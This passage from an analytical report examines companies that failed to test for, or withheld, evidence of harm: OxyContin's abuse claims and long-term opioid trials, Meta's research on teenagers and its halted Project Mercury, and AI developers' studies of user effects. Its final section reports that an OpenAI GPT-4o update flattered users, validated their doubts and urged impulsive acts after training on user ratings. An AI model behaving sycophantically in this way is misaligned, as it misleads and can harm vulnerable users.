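The claim on the OxyContin label rested on that sort of inference. Robert Reder, who had discussed the label with the FDA for Purdue, agreed in a deposition that the company had given the agency no studies showing that this form of the drug was less liable to abuse. Marketplace's *Purdue Pharma L.P. Response* (2017) reproduces his testimony along with the company's defence. Purdue said that the FDA had suggested the sentence and had not required clinical studies to support it. Marketplace had noticed that the sentence was missing from a December 1994 draft of the label but appeared in an August 1995 draft, after a focus group in March 1995. Purdue denied that the focus group or its marketing department had influenced the sentence.

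Purdue and the FDA had some grounds for the belief. Doctors had prescribed MS Contin, Purdue's slow-release morphine, for years without significant reports of abuse. Purdue also cited six publications, several of which suggested that people prefer drugs that act quickly. In one, a 1995 experiment, volunteers liked a slow-release version of the sedative alprazolam less than the ordinary one.

OxyContin's slow release depended on swallowing the tablet whole. Anyone who crushed a tablet could get a dose meant for twelve hours all at once. An FDA official later told the Senate that the agency had expected less abuse because OxyContin, "when taken properly", would not cause a sudden high, but people who abuse a drug may not take it properly. Purdue could have asked experienced users to compare crushed and whole tablets. The alprazolam experiment shows that researchers already knew how to run this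 kind of study.

On the six-step scale, this seems to be a study that nobody proposed. The FDA shares the responsibility because, by Purdue's account, the agency wrote the sentence. Neither had received reports of widespread abuse when the drug was approved, and the FDA said it had not predicted any. But the lack of a study was more serious than an ordinary gap in knowledge, because the label gave doctors a reason to think OxyContin was safer than other opioids. In July 2001, after reports of widespread abuse, the FDA and Purdue removed the sentence. The 2001 label instead carried a boxed warning that the drug had "an abuse liability similar to morphine".

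### Ten years of studying the new tablet

In November 2007 Purdue applied to sell a version of OxyContin whose slow-release features were meant to be harder to defeat, according to the FDA's *Division Director Summary Review for Regulatory Action* (2009). The new tablet is hard to crush, and in a little water it turns into a gel that will not pass easily through a needle. This time there was an abuse liability study, in which volunteers who snorted the crushed new tablet liked it less than the crushed original or plain oxycodone powder.

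The new tablet went on sale in 2010. In April 2013 the FDA approved a label saying that the tablet's properties were expected to make injection difficult and to reduce abuse by snorting (FDA 2013). The agency also ruled that Purdue had withdrawn the original for safety reasons, so it would not approve generic copies of the old tablet. Purdue therefore had a commercial as well as a medical interest in that ruling. The FDA had looked at data on abuse since the launch, but the label included only the laboratory studies and the studies of how much people liked the drug's effects, according to Pink Sheet's *OxyContin's Abuse-Deterrent Claims Strong, But Stronger Claims Possible*.

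Purdue Pharma was more confident, telling the FDA in a 2012 petition that its monitoring was "already confirming" less misuse of the new tablet. The same petition asked the agency to require rigorous laboratory tests and studies in people before approving any generic copy. Purdue had not done this kind of testing on the original tablet, which it sold without an abuse liability study.

Finding out whether a tablet reduces abuse in the population is much harder than finding out whether volunteers like it. People can still swallow too many tablets or switch from OxyContin to heroin. Other things also changed after 2010, such as states closing clinics that prescribed opioids carelessly. Suppose that reports of OxyContin abuse fell by 40 per cent while reports for other prescription opioids fell by 25 per cent. If the other opioids show what would have happened anyway, the new tablet reduced OxyContin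 reports from 75 to 60 per cent of their original level. That is a fall of 20 per cent, half of what a simple before-and-after comparison suggests. Even that estimate is wrong if users moved from OxyContin to the other opioids.

The FDA had required Purdue to study the question after the launch. Its outside advisers reviewed the results in September 2020, when the tablet had been on sale for ten years. Most accepted that snorting and injecting OxyContin had become less common, but they did not think the studies had shown that overall abuse of the drug or overdoses had fallen.

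### Why short trials supported years of use

Purdue Pharma (2019) defended OxyContin's approval by pointing out that it was based on 24 studies with more than 700 patients, when two good trials would usually have been enough. Fourteen of those studies measured how the body absorbs and clears the drug. The company also says that the original label repeatedly referred to long-term use, but a label can do so even if nobody has studied such use. The FDA stated in 2025 that it had approved OxyContin without data supporting long-term use in many of the patient populations that later received it.

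Companies have typically tested opioids for chronic pain in trials of about 12 weeks or less. That is long enough to show that a drug relieves pain better than a placebo, and regulators and doctors assumed the relief would continue. This is a large assumption for opioids, because patients can develop tolerance, so the same dose relieves less pain, and some become more sensitive to pain.

A short trial is also poor at detecting addiction. A later study of long-term users found that between 1 and 6 per cent became addicted within a year. At a rate of 3 per cent a year, a 12-week trial with 150 patients on the drug would have about one case on average (150 × 0.03 × 12/52), and the trial's doctors might not recognise that case.

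Companies had reasons for keeping opioid trials short. Patients in severe pain will not stay on a placebo for a year, and it would be wrong to make them. If most of the placebo group drops out, the people who remain probably had milder pain at the start, so comparing them with the opioid group is misleading. A longer trial also costs more, and the FDA did not require one for approval.

Many opioid trials try to limit dropout with a design called enriched enrolment and randomised withdrawal. Everyone first takes the opioid. The researchers then randomly assign only those who tolerate and benefit from it to continue or switch to a placebo. If 1,000 people start and 600 reach that stage, the trial measures the benefit for those 600 and reveals little about the 400 who had already stopped. People who switch to the placebo may also suffer withdrawal symptoms, which can feel like the return of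 their pain and so make the opioid look more effective.

But a year-long trial can compare opioids with other painkillers instead of a placebo, so the ethical problem with placebos did not justify having no long-term comparison at all. Erin Krebs and colleagues ran such a trial in clinics for American veterans, with 240 people who had chronic back pain or arthritis pain. Their results, published in 2018, showed no advantage for opioids in how well patients could function after 12 months. The trial was too small to measure rare harms such as overdose. An opioid manufacturer could have paid for a similar trial twenty years earlier.

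### The power to require a study after approval

Companies could often say truthfully that the regulator had not asked for a study. *Socio-historical analysis of the social importance of pharmacovigilance* reports that scientists urged the FDA to request further safety trials of Vioxx, but the agency required only precautions on the label. Once the FDA had approved an ordinary drug, it could negotiate for a study or threaten to withdraw approval, but it had no general power to order a new safety trial. Topol, who blamed the FDA as well as Merck, overstated the agency's authority when he wrote that it could mandate one.

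In 2007, after the Vioxx withdrawal, Congress gave the FDA the power to require a company to study a drug's risks while the drug is on sale. These studies, called postmarketing requirements, fall under section 505(o)(3) of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act. They must assess a known serious risk or a signal of one, or look for an unexpected serious risk that the available data suggest is possible. The FDA has to show that reports of side effects and its own surveillance would not be enough. It can order a clinical trial only if an observational study would not be enough either. It can fine companies that do not comply.

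These conditions resemble the ones that hampered the Environmental Protection Agency, which needed evidence of risk before it could ask for more. The FDA can meet them more easily because it already has the trials submitted for approval and regularly receives reports of side effects. So the 2007 law created a duty to test that depends on the regulator noticing a problem and acting on it.

Companies have often been slow to finish studies of drugs they are already selling. Steven Woloshin and colleagues followed about 600 studies that the FDA had required, or that companies had promised, in 2009 and 2010. Five or six years later, little more than half were complete and about a fifth had not started. Some delays are legitimate, since too few patients may enroll or a better study may make the planned one unnecessary. But a company already selling the drug has little commercial reason to finish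 quickly.

### Long-term opioid studies since 2013

In 2013 the FDA used its new power to require the makers of extended-release and long-acting opioids to conduct observational studies of misuse, addiction and overdose, and a clinical trial lasting at least a year. Because the power concerned safety, the FDA framed the trial around a harm, the increased sensitivity to pain that opioids can cause, and asked the companies to assess the drug's benefit as well. The companies worked as a consortium.

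Two of the observational studies were ready for FDA advisers to discuss in May 2025. For one of them, researchers spent 2017 to 2021 recruiting patients who had recently begun long-term opioid use (FDA, 2025). In one group 978people qualified for at least one analysis, and in another 1,244 did. Over 12 months, about 9 per cent began to abuse prescription opioids, meaning they took them for a psychoactive effect. About 22 per cent began to misuse them, for instance by treating their pain with more than the doctor had prescribed.

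The other study used medical and insurance records of people who began long-term opioid use between 2006 and 2016. Between 1.5 and 4 per cent had an overdose within five years, depending on where they were treated. About 17 per cent of first overdoses were fatal. The researchers lost track of about 80 per cent of the patients, and the entry rules may have selected people at lower risk, so the true figures could be higher.

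Neither study randomly assigned similar patients to go without opioids, so they can't show how many of these harms long-term treatment caused. They also did not test whether the drugs still relieved pain after a year. A doctor could learn from them that perhaps one new long-term patient in fifty will overdose within five years, but not what benefit to weigh against that risk.

On 31 July 2025 the FDA nevertheless told companies to change the labels of all opioid painkillers. They had to add the new risk estimates, emphasise that higher doses are more dangerous, and delete the phrase "extended treatment period", which readers could take to mean that data supported indefinite use. The agency gave them 30 days to submit the new wording, according to Bloomberg Law's *FDA Orders Opioid Safety Label Overhaul on Long-Term Risks* (2025).

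The clinical trial was much harder to start. In April 2023, ten years after the original order, the FDA was still asking its advisers how to design it. The agency presented a design for a year-long randomised withdrawal trial, but several advisers doubted it would answer the question, partly because withdrawal symptoms could distort the comparison. When the FDA changed the labels in 2025, it said a randomised trial of the risks and benefits of long-term use was still to come.

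The manufacturers' long-term opioid trial has to recruit patients and then follow them for a year, so it is very unlikely to have produced results by October 2026. Studies that the FDA ordered in 2013 have given doctors estimates of the danger of prescribing opioids for years, but doctors still lack results from the long-term trial some thirty years after OxyContin went on sale.

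## Meta and research on harm to young users

Unlike drug companies, social media companies do not need a regulator's approval to launch a product. Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, studied their effects on teenagers even though nobody required it to. It employs hundreds of researchers, who can survey users and compare their answers with records of what they did in the app. Outsiders can't see these records unless Meta supplies them. The dispute over Meta concerns research that it did but kept to itself, as well as research that former employees say it prevented.

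### The 2021 leak

In September 2021 Frances Haugen, a former Meta employee, revealed a large set of internal documents known as the Facebook Papers, according to *Youth Online Harms and Project Daisy* (2023), a Shorenstein Center case study. *Plaintiffs’ Corrected Omnibus Opposition to Defendants’ Motions for Summary Judgment* (2025), filed by American school districts that are suing Meta and other platforms, describes some of the research. In 2019 Meta surveyed 30,000 Instagram users, in May and again in October. Teenagers reported significantly more bad experiences than adults on 11 of the survey's 18 problems. In separate research on people aged 13 to 17, one in five said Instagram made them feel worse about themselves. Of those who had felt unattractive, 41 per cent said the feeling had started on Instagram.

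These figures record what teenagers believed was causing their feelings, and those beliefs could be wrong. Later summaries often presented the beliefs as established effects. Senator Richard Blumenthal said at a 2025 hearing that Meta's researchers had found that Instagram worsens body image issues for one in three girls. In the version that the school districts quote, 32 per cent of girls said that when they felt bad about their bodies, Instagram made them feel worse.

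After the leak, Meta published the presentations with annotations that played down their conclusions, according to the school districts. One of the researchers testified that the annotations made it "sound like I was just guessing". Another employee accepted that Meta had to dispute the causal claim in public, but asked why it was so hard to take responsibility internally for users' bad experiences.

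The 2019 surveys belong at the step of the six-step scale where a company gets results and withholds them. Companies don't publish most of their customer surveys, but these concerned possible harm to children, and the public learned of them only because an employee leaked them.

### What former staff say happened next

Two former Meta researchers testified to a Senate subcommittee on 9 September 2025. Jason Sattizahn, a neuroscientist by training, worked at Meta from 2018 to 2024. Cayce Savage worked there from 2019 to 2023 and led research on the safety of young people in virtual reality. Four other current and former researchers joined their disclosure to Congress, which included sworn declarations and thousands of pages of documents.

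Sattizahn (2025), in *Written Statement of Jason Sattizahn*, told the senators that Meta responded to Haugen's leak by tightening its control of research. Researchers on sensitive subjects such as safety and young people each had to get a company lawyer's approval for their plans, data and reports at every stage. Savage (2025), in *Questions for the Record for Cayce Savage*, quotes an internal explanation of the changes, in which Meta wrote that it now had to balance its "culture of openness" against "the risks that naturally stem from conducting and sharing research on sensitive topics". Meta evidently saw a risk in doing the research as well as in leaks, since it could have addressed leaks alone by restricting who read the reports.

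The allegations cover all six steps of the scale. Meta bought the headset maker Oculus in 2014, but *Statement of Cayce Savage* (2025) says that the company had nobody dedicated to studying whether its VR software was safe for children until Savage took the job in 2022. For most of that time, perhaps nobody proposed such a study. But Meta had a warning sign, because existing research indicated that children would be among the keenest early users.

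Meta also allegedly refused to allow other proposed studies. Savage says the company would not let her investigate what kinds of harm children were experiencing in VR or how common it was. Its lawyers never permitted her to do research with children under 13, even while Meta was preparing to lower the minimum age for its headsets from 13 to 10. She resorted to reading public app reviews. Sattizahn, in *Questions for the Record for Jason Sattizahn*, says lawyers often told him that a study could not go ahead because it would be "risky" for Meta to know what the data showed, which would be a clear case of strategic ignorance if true.

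Savage also proposed Project Horton, a study of ways to estimate VR users' ages, for instance from their height or the distance between their pupils. Meta approved the study but later decided not to run it. Work apparently never started, so this is closer to refusing a study than to stopping one. Both witnesses say Meta had a reason to avoid better information about users' ages. If it learned that children below the minimum age were using its headsets, it would have to remove their accounts, which would reduce the usage figures it relies on to impress shareholders.

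The third step is to design research that is unlikely to find harm. In one of Sattizahn's surveys, 44 per cent of VR users reported some harm in the previous three weeks, ranging from rudeness to sexual advances. Harm had caused anxiety or stress for 47 per cent of women and 23 per cent of men. Sattizahn says Meta then removed all questions about emotional or psychological harm from his research. He recalls that when he objected, a company lawyer replied, "I know, this is ridiculous, but we have to do it."

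He alleges that Meta also issued stop-work orders while research was under way, which is the fourth step. He says that lawyers edited the results in nearly all his reports after the leak, and that Meta told him to present the harms he had found in its VR products as an industry-wide problem. These last two claims belong to the fifth step because they concern existing results.

In the most serious allegation, Sattizahn says Meta ordered him to erase evidence from research in Germany. A family there had told interviewers that a child under 13 had faced sexual demands while using Meta's headset.

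### Meta's denial

A Meta spokesperson called the claims "nonsense" and said they relied on selectively leaked documents, according to Fox News. The company said it had never had a blanket ban on research with young people and had approved nearly 180 studies related to its VR division since the start of 2022, on issues including youth safety and well-being.

The number of approved studies rules out a blanket ban, but neither witness alleged one. Sattizahn says he and the other whistleblowers ran many of those studies themselves. Savage points out that approval does not mean a study took place, as Project Horton shows. A list of refused proposals, with the reasons for each refusal, would be more informative than the number approved.

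Meta also told the Washington Post, in an article Savage quotes at length, that lawyers only offer advice and that research leaders decide which studies to pursue. This may be compatible with part of the witnesses' account. If a research director always follows the lawyers' advice, a study they call risky won't be done, even though they never formally vetoed it. Savage says her research leaders repeatedly told the team to defer to the lawyers. However, Meta also says its lawyers never edit research results, which contradicts the witnesses. Successive drafts of the reports, with a record of who changed them, could show who is right.

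Meta neither confirmed nor disputed the German deletion, but said privacy law requires companies to delete information collected from children under 13 without a parent's verifiable consent. The researchers reply that they never interviewed the child or recorded anything that identified him, and that his mother consented. A recording of a family can identify a child even if nobody gives his name, so Meta may have had a reason to delete it. But Meta could have kept an anonymous note of what the family reported, and if Sattizahn is right that Meta wanted to get rid of the evidence, privacy does not explain the order to delete it.

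Sattizahn may have a grievance. Senator Charles Grassley said that Meta fired Sattizahn six months after he raised concerns about its compliance with children's privacy law (Senate Judiciary Committee, *Hidden Harms*, 2026, official hearing record). But some of the six researchers still worked at Meta when they made the disclosure, so they had a good deal to lose.

Research on young people continued after 2021. The school districts describe a study that Meta launched in 2023 to follow 4,000 American teenagers through a school year. It began only after what an internal document called a "senior leadership-level legal escalation", and one employee objected to giving it a catchy acronym because that would make it sound more interesting "when/if it leaks". In the early results, 28 per cent of the teenagers reported difficulty controlling their use of Instagram. The districts say that Meta never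 disclosed the findings. If so, Meta learned about harm in this case despite the lawyers' review, but did not tell the public.

### Project Mercury

The most informative study that Meta gave up was an experiment designed in late 2019, before Haugen's leak. Meta planned the trial, code-named Project Mercury, with the survey firm Nielsen. Researchers would ask randomly chosen people to stop using Facebook and Instagram for a month, while a comparison group carried on as usual. They would measure effects on well-being, political polarisation, news consumption and daily social life, using surveys and records from the two services and participants' smartphones.

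The random choice was the main advantage over the teenage surveys, because people who choose to use Facebook less may already have been happier. Meta's staff described the plan as "much higher quality" than existing research and as one of the company's first attempts to measure Facebook's causal effect on people's lives.

In Meta's pilot tests, people who stopped using Facebook for a week reported less depression, anxiety, loneliness and social comparison. According to the school districts, Meta then halted the project on the grounds that the "existing media narrative" about the company had biased participants' answers.

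Some employees disagreed. One wrote that the study "does show causal impact on social comparison". Nick Clegg, a senior executive, asked whether Meta could attribute the whole effect to what people had heard in the media. Another employee worried that if Meta withheld bad results and they leaked, the company would look like the tobacco firms that knew cigarettes were harmful and kept that to themselves.

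The districts also accuse Meta of lying to Congress. In December 2020, about three months after the date on the pilot's results, senators asked Meta in writing whether it could determine if heavier use by teenage girls had any correlation with signs of depression or anxiety, and Meta answered no. The pilot does not show that this answer was false, because it tested the effect of a break and, as the districts describe it, did not single out teenage girls. A 2019 internal finding that young people openly blamed Instagram for their increased anxiety and depression is more relevant, but it is based on their opinions and does not measure a correlation.

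Meta spokesman Andy Stone said the company stopped the study because its method was flawed, according to Insurance Journal's *Meta Buried ‘Causal’ Evidence of Social Media Harm, Court Filings Allege* (2025). In posts quoted by Fast Company, he argued that the only participants who felt better after giving up Facebook were those who already thought it was bad for them. He said published deactivation studies, in which people also give up a platform for a time, had shown the same thing, and that none of this revealed the effect of using Facebook.

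### What would have settled the question

Stone's objection is reasonable. Choosing people at random shows that asking them to stop using Facebook caused them to report feeling better, but not why. They may have felt better because Facebook had been making them anxious, or because they expected a break to help. The effect could therefore be causal, as the employee thought, even if it came from expectations, as Stone said.

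Drug trials deal with this problem by giving the comparison group a placebo, but a trial of quitting Facebook can't do that because people know whether they are using it. A follow-up trial could instead have asked participants beforehand whether they thought Facebook was bad for them. If people who thought it was harmless also felt better after stopping, a belief that Facebook is harmful could not explain the whole effect. If only those who thought it was harmful felt better, the result would be ambiguous, because some of them may have come to that belief after Facebook actually harmed them.

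A better study would also vary people's expectations at random. Half the participants could read an accurate account of the evidence that breaks help, and the other half an accurate account of that evidence's weaknesses. Half of each group would then stop using Facebook. If stopping lowered anxiety by 6 points on a 100-point scale in the first group and by 2 points in the second, expectations would account for at least 4 of the 6 points and the break itself for at most 2.

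Such a trial has to be large. A simple trial needs about 16/0.1², or 1,600, people in each of its two groups to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting an improvement of a tenth of a standard deviation (a measure of how much people's scores vary). Detecting whether the effect of stopping differs by that much between two sets of expectations takes about four times as many people, or 12,800 in total. A university might struggle to recruit that many, but Meta had already surveyed 30,000 Instagram users twice in one year.

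Meta could also have avoided the problem with an experiment that only it could run. The school districts quote internal research in which two thirds of teenagers with problematic late-night use had started a session from a notification. Meta could have held back night-time notifications for a random group of users and compared their sleep and mood with everyone else's a few months later. Most people would not have noticed the change, so they would have had little reason to expect to feel better. The experiment would still have needed some form of consent, especially for teenagers, but sending fewer notifications at night carries little risk.

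Independent deactivation experiments can't fill the gap on their own. Stone says they find the same improvement as the pilot, so Meta's result is unlikely to be a fluke. In December 2020, a Meta data scientist cited an experiment in which a month away from Facebook improved people's own ratings of their well-being, so the benefit may last longer than a week. But participants in these studies also know they have stopped, so the studies share the weakness Stone identified. If he is right that they show nothing about Facebook's actual effect, Meta had even more reason to run a trial that would.

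According to LegalReader, Stone said that Mercury was only a pilot for more complex research, and that Meta had designed it to overcome the effect of expectations. Researchers usually run a pilot to find flaws before the main study begins. Meta may have concluded that no affordable design would work, but Stone's published comments do not explain why it couldn't fix this one. The asbestos companies had similarly called Gardner's mouse experiment inconclusive and then declined to repeat it.

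Mercury therefore belongs on two steps of the scale. The full trial is undone science, because Meta began the project and stopped it after seeing the pilot results. The pilot is a result that Meta found and withheld. Researchers often leave pilots unpublished, and a flawed one might have misled people. But if Meta's data show that only people who distrusted Facebook felt better, publishing that comparison would support its defence.

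### Verdicts and a settlement

The school districts' lawyers filed their account of Project Mercury in November 2025 to stop the judge from dismissing the case before trial. Meta accused the plaintiffs' lawyers of quoting its documents selectively. Meta's *Beyond the Headlines* (2026) said the evidence would show the company "deeply and responsibly confronting tough questions" and doing research. It also argued that blaming teenagers' troubles on one factor ignores others, such as academic pressure and substance abuse.

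In the *Social Media MDL Public Nuisance Order*, the judge let the claims of the first district, Breathitt in Kentucky, go forward. She also denied Meta summary judgment in a separate case brought by the states. In the *Order Denying Defendant’s Motion for Summary Judgment*, she noted that neither side had yet identified the actual statements by Meta that the states considered deceptive. Such rulings allow a case to go to trial but don't establish that the plaintiffs' version of Project Mercury is correct.

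In March 2026 a Los Angeles jury found against Meta in *KGM v. Meta and Google*. In *Testimony of Rachel Lanier* (2026), Lanier, one of the trial lawyers, describes it as the first social media addiction case ever decided. A New Mexico jury also found Meta liable for harming children, and the company still faced more than 2,000 lawsuits, according to *Statement on Meta’s Reaction to Recent Lawsuits* (2026) by Common Sense Media, a campaign group. The group called for independent oversight of Meta.

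In August 2026, Meta agreed to pay $17 billion and change its products to settle a lawsuit by 47 states, according to the Pew Research Center. In its own summary of the agreement, Meta promises to evaluate regularly how often teenagers are exposed to potentially harmful experiences, and to draw on research and expert input.

This promise is a limited duty to test. Counting how often teenagers see something harmful does not show how it affects them, which was the question behind Project Mercury. Meta will also be measuring its own performance, and the promise as Meta words it does not commit the company to publishing the results or sharing data with outside researchers. DuPont's settlement over PFOA went further, because DuPont had to pay for scientists chosen by both sides, and both sides had to accept their findings.

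In January 2024 Meta announced a pilot programme with the Center for Open Science, a non-profit, to share Instagram data with outside researchers studying well-being. The centre selects the proposals, but Sattizahn says Meta can in effect veto a study because it reviews each request for data. The data also leave out the posts and messages that people saw, so a researcher might find that heavy users are unhappier but be unable to tell whether they had been looking at diet advice or football. Meta justifies such limits by citing users' privacy, which is a serious concern, but Sattizahn argues that researchers could work with fuller data in a secure setting.

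### Why the leak may have discouraged research

Haugen's leak made Meta's findings public and showed the company that its own research could be used against it. Plaintiffs could quote the 2019 surveys and the Mercury pilot because Meta had done the research and kept records of it. Insurance Journal reported that the school districts' allegations against TikTok, Google and Snapchat were mostly less detailed than those against Meta. The other companies may have behaved better, lawyers may have obtained fewer of their documents, or the companies may have studied harm less and so left less evidence. If they did study it less, an executive comparing the cases could conclude that research on harm is a liability.

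Savage told the senators she feared that her testimony would put her former colleagues, and user research at Meta generally, at risk. Employees who leak research may help today's users but harm future ones if the company responds by refusing further studies.

The districts accuse Meta of failing to warn users and of misleading the public, so Meta might have been in a stronger position if it had published its findings and acted on them. Publishing would still have been risky, because any admission of harm can help a plaintiff. Avoiding research doesn't guarantee protection either, since the districts accuse Snap, the owner of Snapchat, of "willful blindness". But they have to show that Snap avoided knowledge it could have had, which is usually harder than quoting a company's own survey.

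## What AI developers have and have not studied about effects on users

AI developers have published little research on how their products affect users, though they may have done more than they have published. People tell chatbots about their marriages, illnesses and money troubles, so OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, may hold more intimate records of its users than Meta does. Outsiders see only the conversations that users share or the company releases.

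### How much research the developers publish

In *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (2025), Strauss, Moure and colleagues collected 9,439 papers on generative AI from January 2020 to March 2025. Each paper had an author at one of five companies (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) or six American universities. They searched titles and abstracts for words such as "risk", "bias" and "alignment" to find research on safety and reliability, then had an OpenAI model check the matches. That left 1,178 papers, which a model sorted into eight categories.

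The companies' safety papers were concentrated in alignment, which means training a model to behave as people intend, and in testing and evaluation. By a rough estimate, only 15 to 35 per cent of the testing and evaluation papers dealt substantively with models already in use.

Strauss and colleagues also searched the full collection for eight high-stakes topics, including medicine, finance, misinformation and behavioural problems such as persuasion. They split credit for each paper among its authors' institutions. By this count, 67 of the companies' 1,527 papers (4 per cent) covered one of these topics, compared with 217 of the universities' 3,578 (6 per cent).

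These are shares of all research on generative AI, much of which is meant to make models work better. By the same count, the companies had 255 safety papers, so if all 67 were among them, they would make up about a quarter of the companies' safety research.

Academics neglected these topics almost as much as companies did, so the profit motive can't fully explain the gap. University researchers do have the excuse that they lack data on how people use the products. But companies' choice of topics suggests that commercial interest had some influence. Companies devoted 16 of every 1,000 papers to accuracy, which covers invented facts and coding errors, compared with 8 for universities. For misinformation, the rates were 5 per 1,000 for companies and 15 for universities. Paying customers notice when a chatbot invents facts, whereas misinformation often harms people who aren't customers. Both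 groups published only about 4 papers per 1,000 on behavioural problems.

The count covers only published research, so it misses any studies that companies kept to themselves. Strauss and colleagues mention reports that Google DeepMind was holding papers back for competitive reasons. The count also excludes system cards, in which developers describe the safety tests on a new model.

### The four-week trial by OpenAI and MIT

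The keyword search was also likely to miss one of the most relevant studies, a randomised trial of ChatGPT's effects on loneliness and dependence that researchers from OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) released in March 2025. Its title and abstract contain none of the behavioural terms that Strauss and colleagues list, such as "addictive" or "sycophancy".

*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes the trial. Participants agreed to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. The researchers randomly assigned them to text, a neutral voice or a more expressive "engaging" voice, and to personal topics, impersonal topics or topics of their own choice. That made nine groups of about 109 people. Questionnaires measured their loneliness, how much they socialised, their emotional dependence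 on the chatbot, and compulsive or otherwise problematic use.

Among people who spent the same amount of time with ChatGPT, those using either voice ended the month slightly less lonely and less dependent on it than those using text. The advantage faded with longer use. The voices also led people to spend more time with ChatGPT, 6.16 minutes a day for the engaging voice compared with 4.35 for text. If that extra time is harmful, comparing people who spent equal time leaves out part of the voices' harm.

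People who spent more time using ChatGPT were lonelier, more dependent on it and less sociable at the end of the study. But the researchers did not assign how long each person used it, and people who already socialised little tended to use it slightly more. The companion paper, *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (Phang, Lampe and colleagues, 2025), reports a correlation of −0.217 between time spent and the change in socialising, so time spent accounts for only about 5 per cent of the variation in that change between people.

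The average participant became a little less lonely and a little less sociable over the month. Every group used a chatbot, however, so the holidays or the season might explain both changes. Fang and colleagues acknowledge this, and add that four weeks may be too short to show longer-term effects. Participants were light users, averaging 5.32 minutes a day. The heaviest user averaged less than 28 minutes, so the trial provides little evidence about people who talk to a chatbot for hours every night. Only 981 of the 2,539 people recruited completed the study.

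OpenAI had much more data on its ordinary users. Phang and colleagues ran automated classifiers over more than three million conversations, looking for signs such as loneliness or affection for the chatbot, without anyone reading the text. They also followed about 6,000 heavy users of ChatGPT's voice mode for up to three months. Most of these users rarely showed any given sign, but a few showed it in more than half of their conversations. Some users' conversations became more emotional over time, but the researchers could not tell whether the chatbot or events in the users' lives were the cause.

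Outsiders can check some of this work. The researchers registered the trial's questions in advance, an independent ethics board approved the trial, and seven of the eleven authors worked at MIT. The researchers also published the instructions for their classifiers. But outsiders cannot repeat the analysis of the three million conversations without OpenAI's records.

### The update that flattered its users

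OpenAI had not yet made this kind of research part of its pre-release checks when it released a new version of GPT-4o a month later. ChatGPT then had 500 million weekly users, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. The new version was markedly more sycophantic, flattering people and agreeing with them too readily. OpenAI admits in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that the model also validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI finished the release on 25 April and began withdrawing it three days later.

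OpenAI trains its models partly by scoring their answers and reinforcing the ones that score well. For this update it added a score based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favour agreeable answers. The company's early assessment was that this and other changes had together weakened the main score's influence, which had been limiting sycophancy.

Before the release, OpenAI ran automated tests of the model's personality and of skills such as maths and coding. Its safety tests mostly covered malicious users, along with sensitive subjects such as suicide. Experts talked to the model to see how it felt to use. The company also ran an A/B test, giving some users the new version and comparing their reactions with everyone else's.

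The automated test results were generally good, and users in the A/B test seemed to like the new version. Some experts said the model felt "slightly off", but OpenAI says none of them explicitly identified sycophancy. OpenAI released the update because users had responded well, and later called that decision wrong.

The A/B test was poorly suited to finding this problem. It measured ratings, preferences and patterns of use, and people often like flattery, so a more sycophantic model could score better because of the trait that made it harmful. On the six-step scale, the test resembles a study designed to be unlikely to find harm, though OpenAI had designed it to compare products, not to measure their effects on well-being.

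Former and current employees have given a harsher account. Slashdot's *How OpenAI Reacted When Some ChatGPT Users Lost Touch with Reality* summarises a New York Times investigation based on interviews with more than 40 of them. The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone reportedly raised concerns but was overruled when the A/B test showed that users kept coming back. The Decoder reports that this team had found the new version too sycophantic, which conflicts with OpenAI's statement that its testers had not explicitly flagged the problem.

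### Oversight or strategic ignorance

OpenAI did not require new models to pass a test for sycophancy. This omission meets, at least in part, four of the five criteria for being blameworthy.

OpenAI had warning signs of sycophancy in GPT-4o. It says its staff had been discussing the risk for a while, and its published rules for the model's behaviour discouraged sycophancy. Anthropic researchers had already found that training on human ratings could encourage it. In March 2025, OpenAI's leaders received a wave of puzzling emails from people who said ChatGPT understood them as no person ever had, according to The Star's *What OpenAI did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (2025), a reprint of the New York Times investigation.

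A feasible method also existed, since researchers elsewhere had measured sycophancy. The test needs only a set of prompts and a way to score the answers, so it would have been cheap for a company of OpenAI's size. Anyone could test the model once it was on sale, but only OpenAI and the people it chose could do so beforehand.

Neither OpenAI's account nor the press reports mention a proposed sycophancy test that managers refused, so they don't show that the company decided not to test for it. OpenAI says that its research on emotional reliance was not yet part of the release process, and that using ChatGPT for deeply personal advice had not been a primary focus. The second point is a weak excuse, because its own researchers had just finished studying emotional use in three million conversations. But one team can study a problem while another releases products without testing for it.

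On this evidence, the missing test was a negligent oversight, and the case for strategic ignorance is weak. But if the employees' account is right, managers already knew that the model was sycophantic and released it because it kept users coming back. They would have learned little from a sycophancy test, so the decision to release the update would be closer to what Alvesson calls wilful ignorance.

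OpenAI promised afterwards to add sycophancy tests, to let concerns about a model's behaviour block a release even when the A/B results look good, and to give more weight to its expert testers. It also planned to let some users volunteer to try new versions early. In October 2025 it added emotional reliance and mental health emergencies other than suicide to the standard safety tests for future models.

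### Counting users in distress

That October, OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) also estimated the share of weekly users whose conversations showed each sign of distress. The numbers of people below assume 800 million weekly users, the figure OpenAI's chief executive had given earlier that month, according to Windows Central's *OpenAI's staggering mental health crisis revealed*.

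| Sign in a user's conversations | Share of weekly users | Approximate number of people |
|---|---|---|
| Possible psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 560,000 |
| Explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1.2 million |
| Possible heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 1.2 million |

The groups overlap, so adding them would overstate the total. OpenAI also warns that small changes in method can greatly alter such estimates, because the signs are rare and its system wrongly flags some people. Suppose that 5 of 10,000 users show signs of psychosis or mania and the system catches 4 of them. If it also flags 3 other users by mistake, it will report a rate of 0.07 per cent, and 3 of the 7 people flagged will be false alarms.

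Some of ChatGPT's hundreds of millions of users would be psychotic or suicidal even if they had never used a chatbot, so even a perfect count of such users would not show how ChatGPT affects people. To estimate its effect, researchers would have to compare its users with similar people who use it less, or who use a different version.

The four-week trial could reveal little about severe harm. At a rate of 0.07 per cent a week, a group of 981 people would average about 0.7 cases in any given week, with a roughly even chance of none. Phang and colleagues recommended that future research concentrate on the heaviest users, because an average over everyone can hide harm to a small group.

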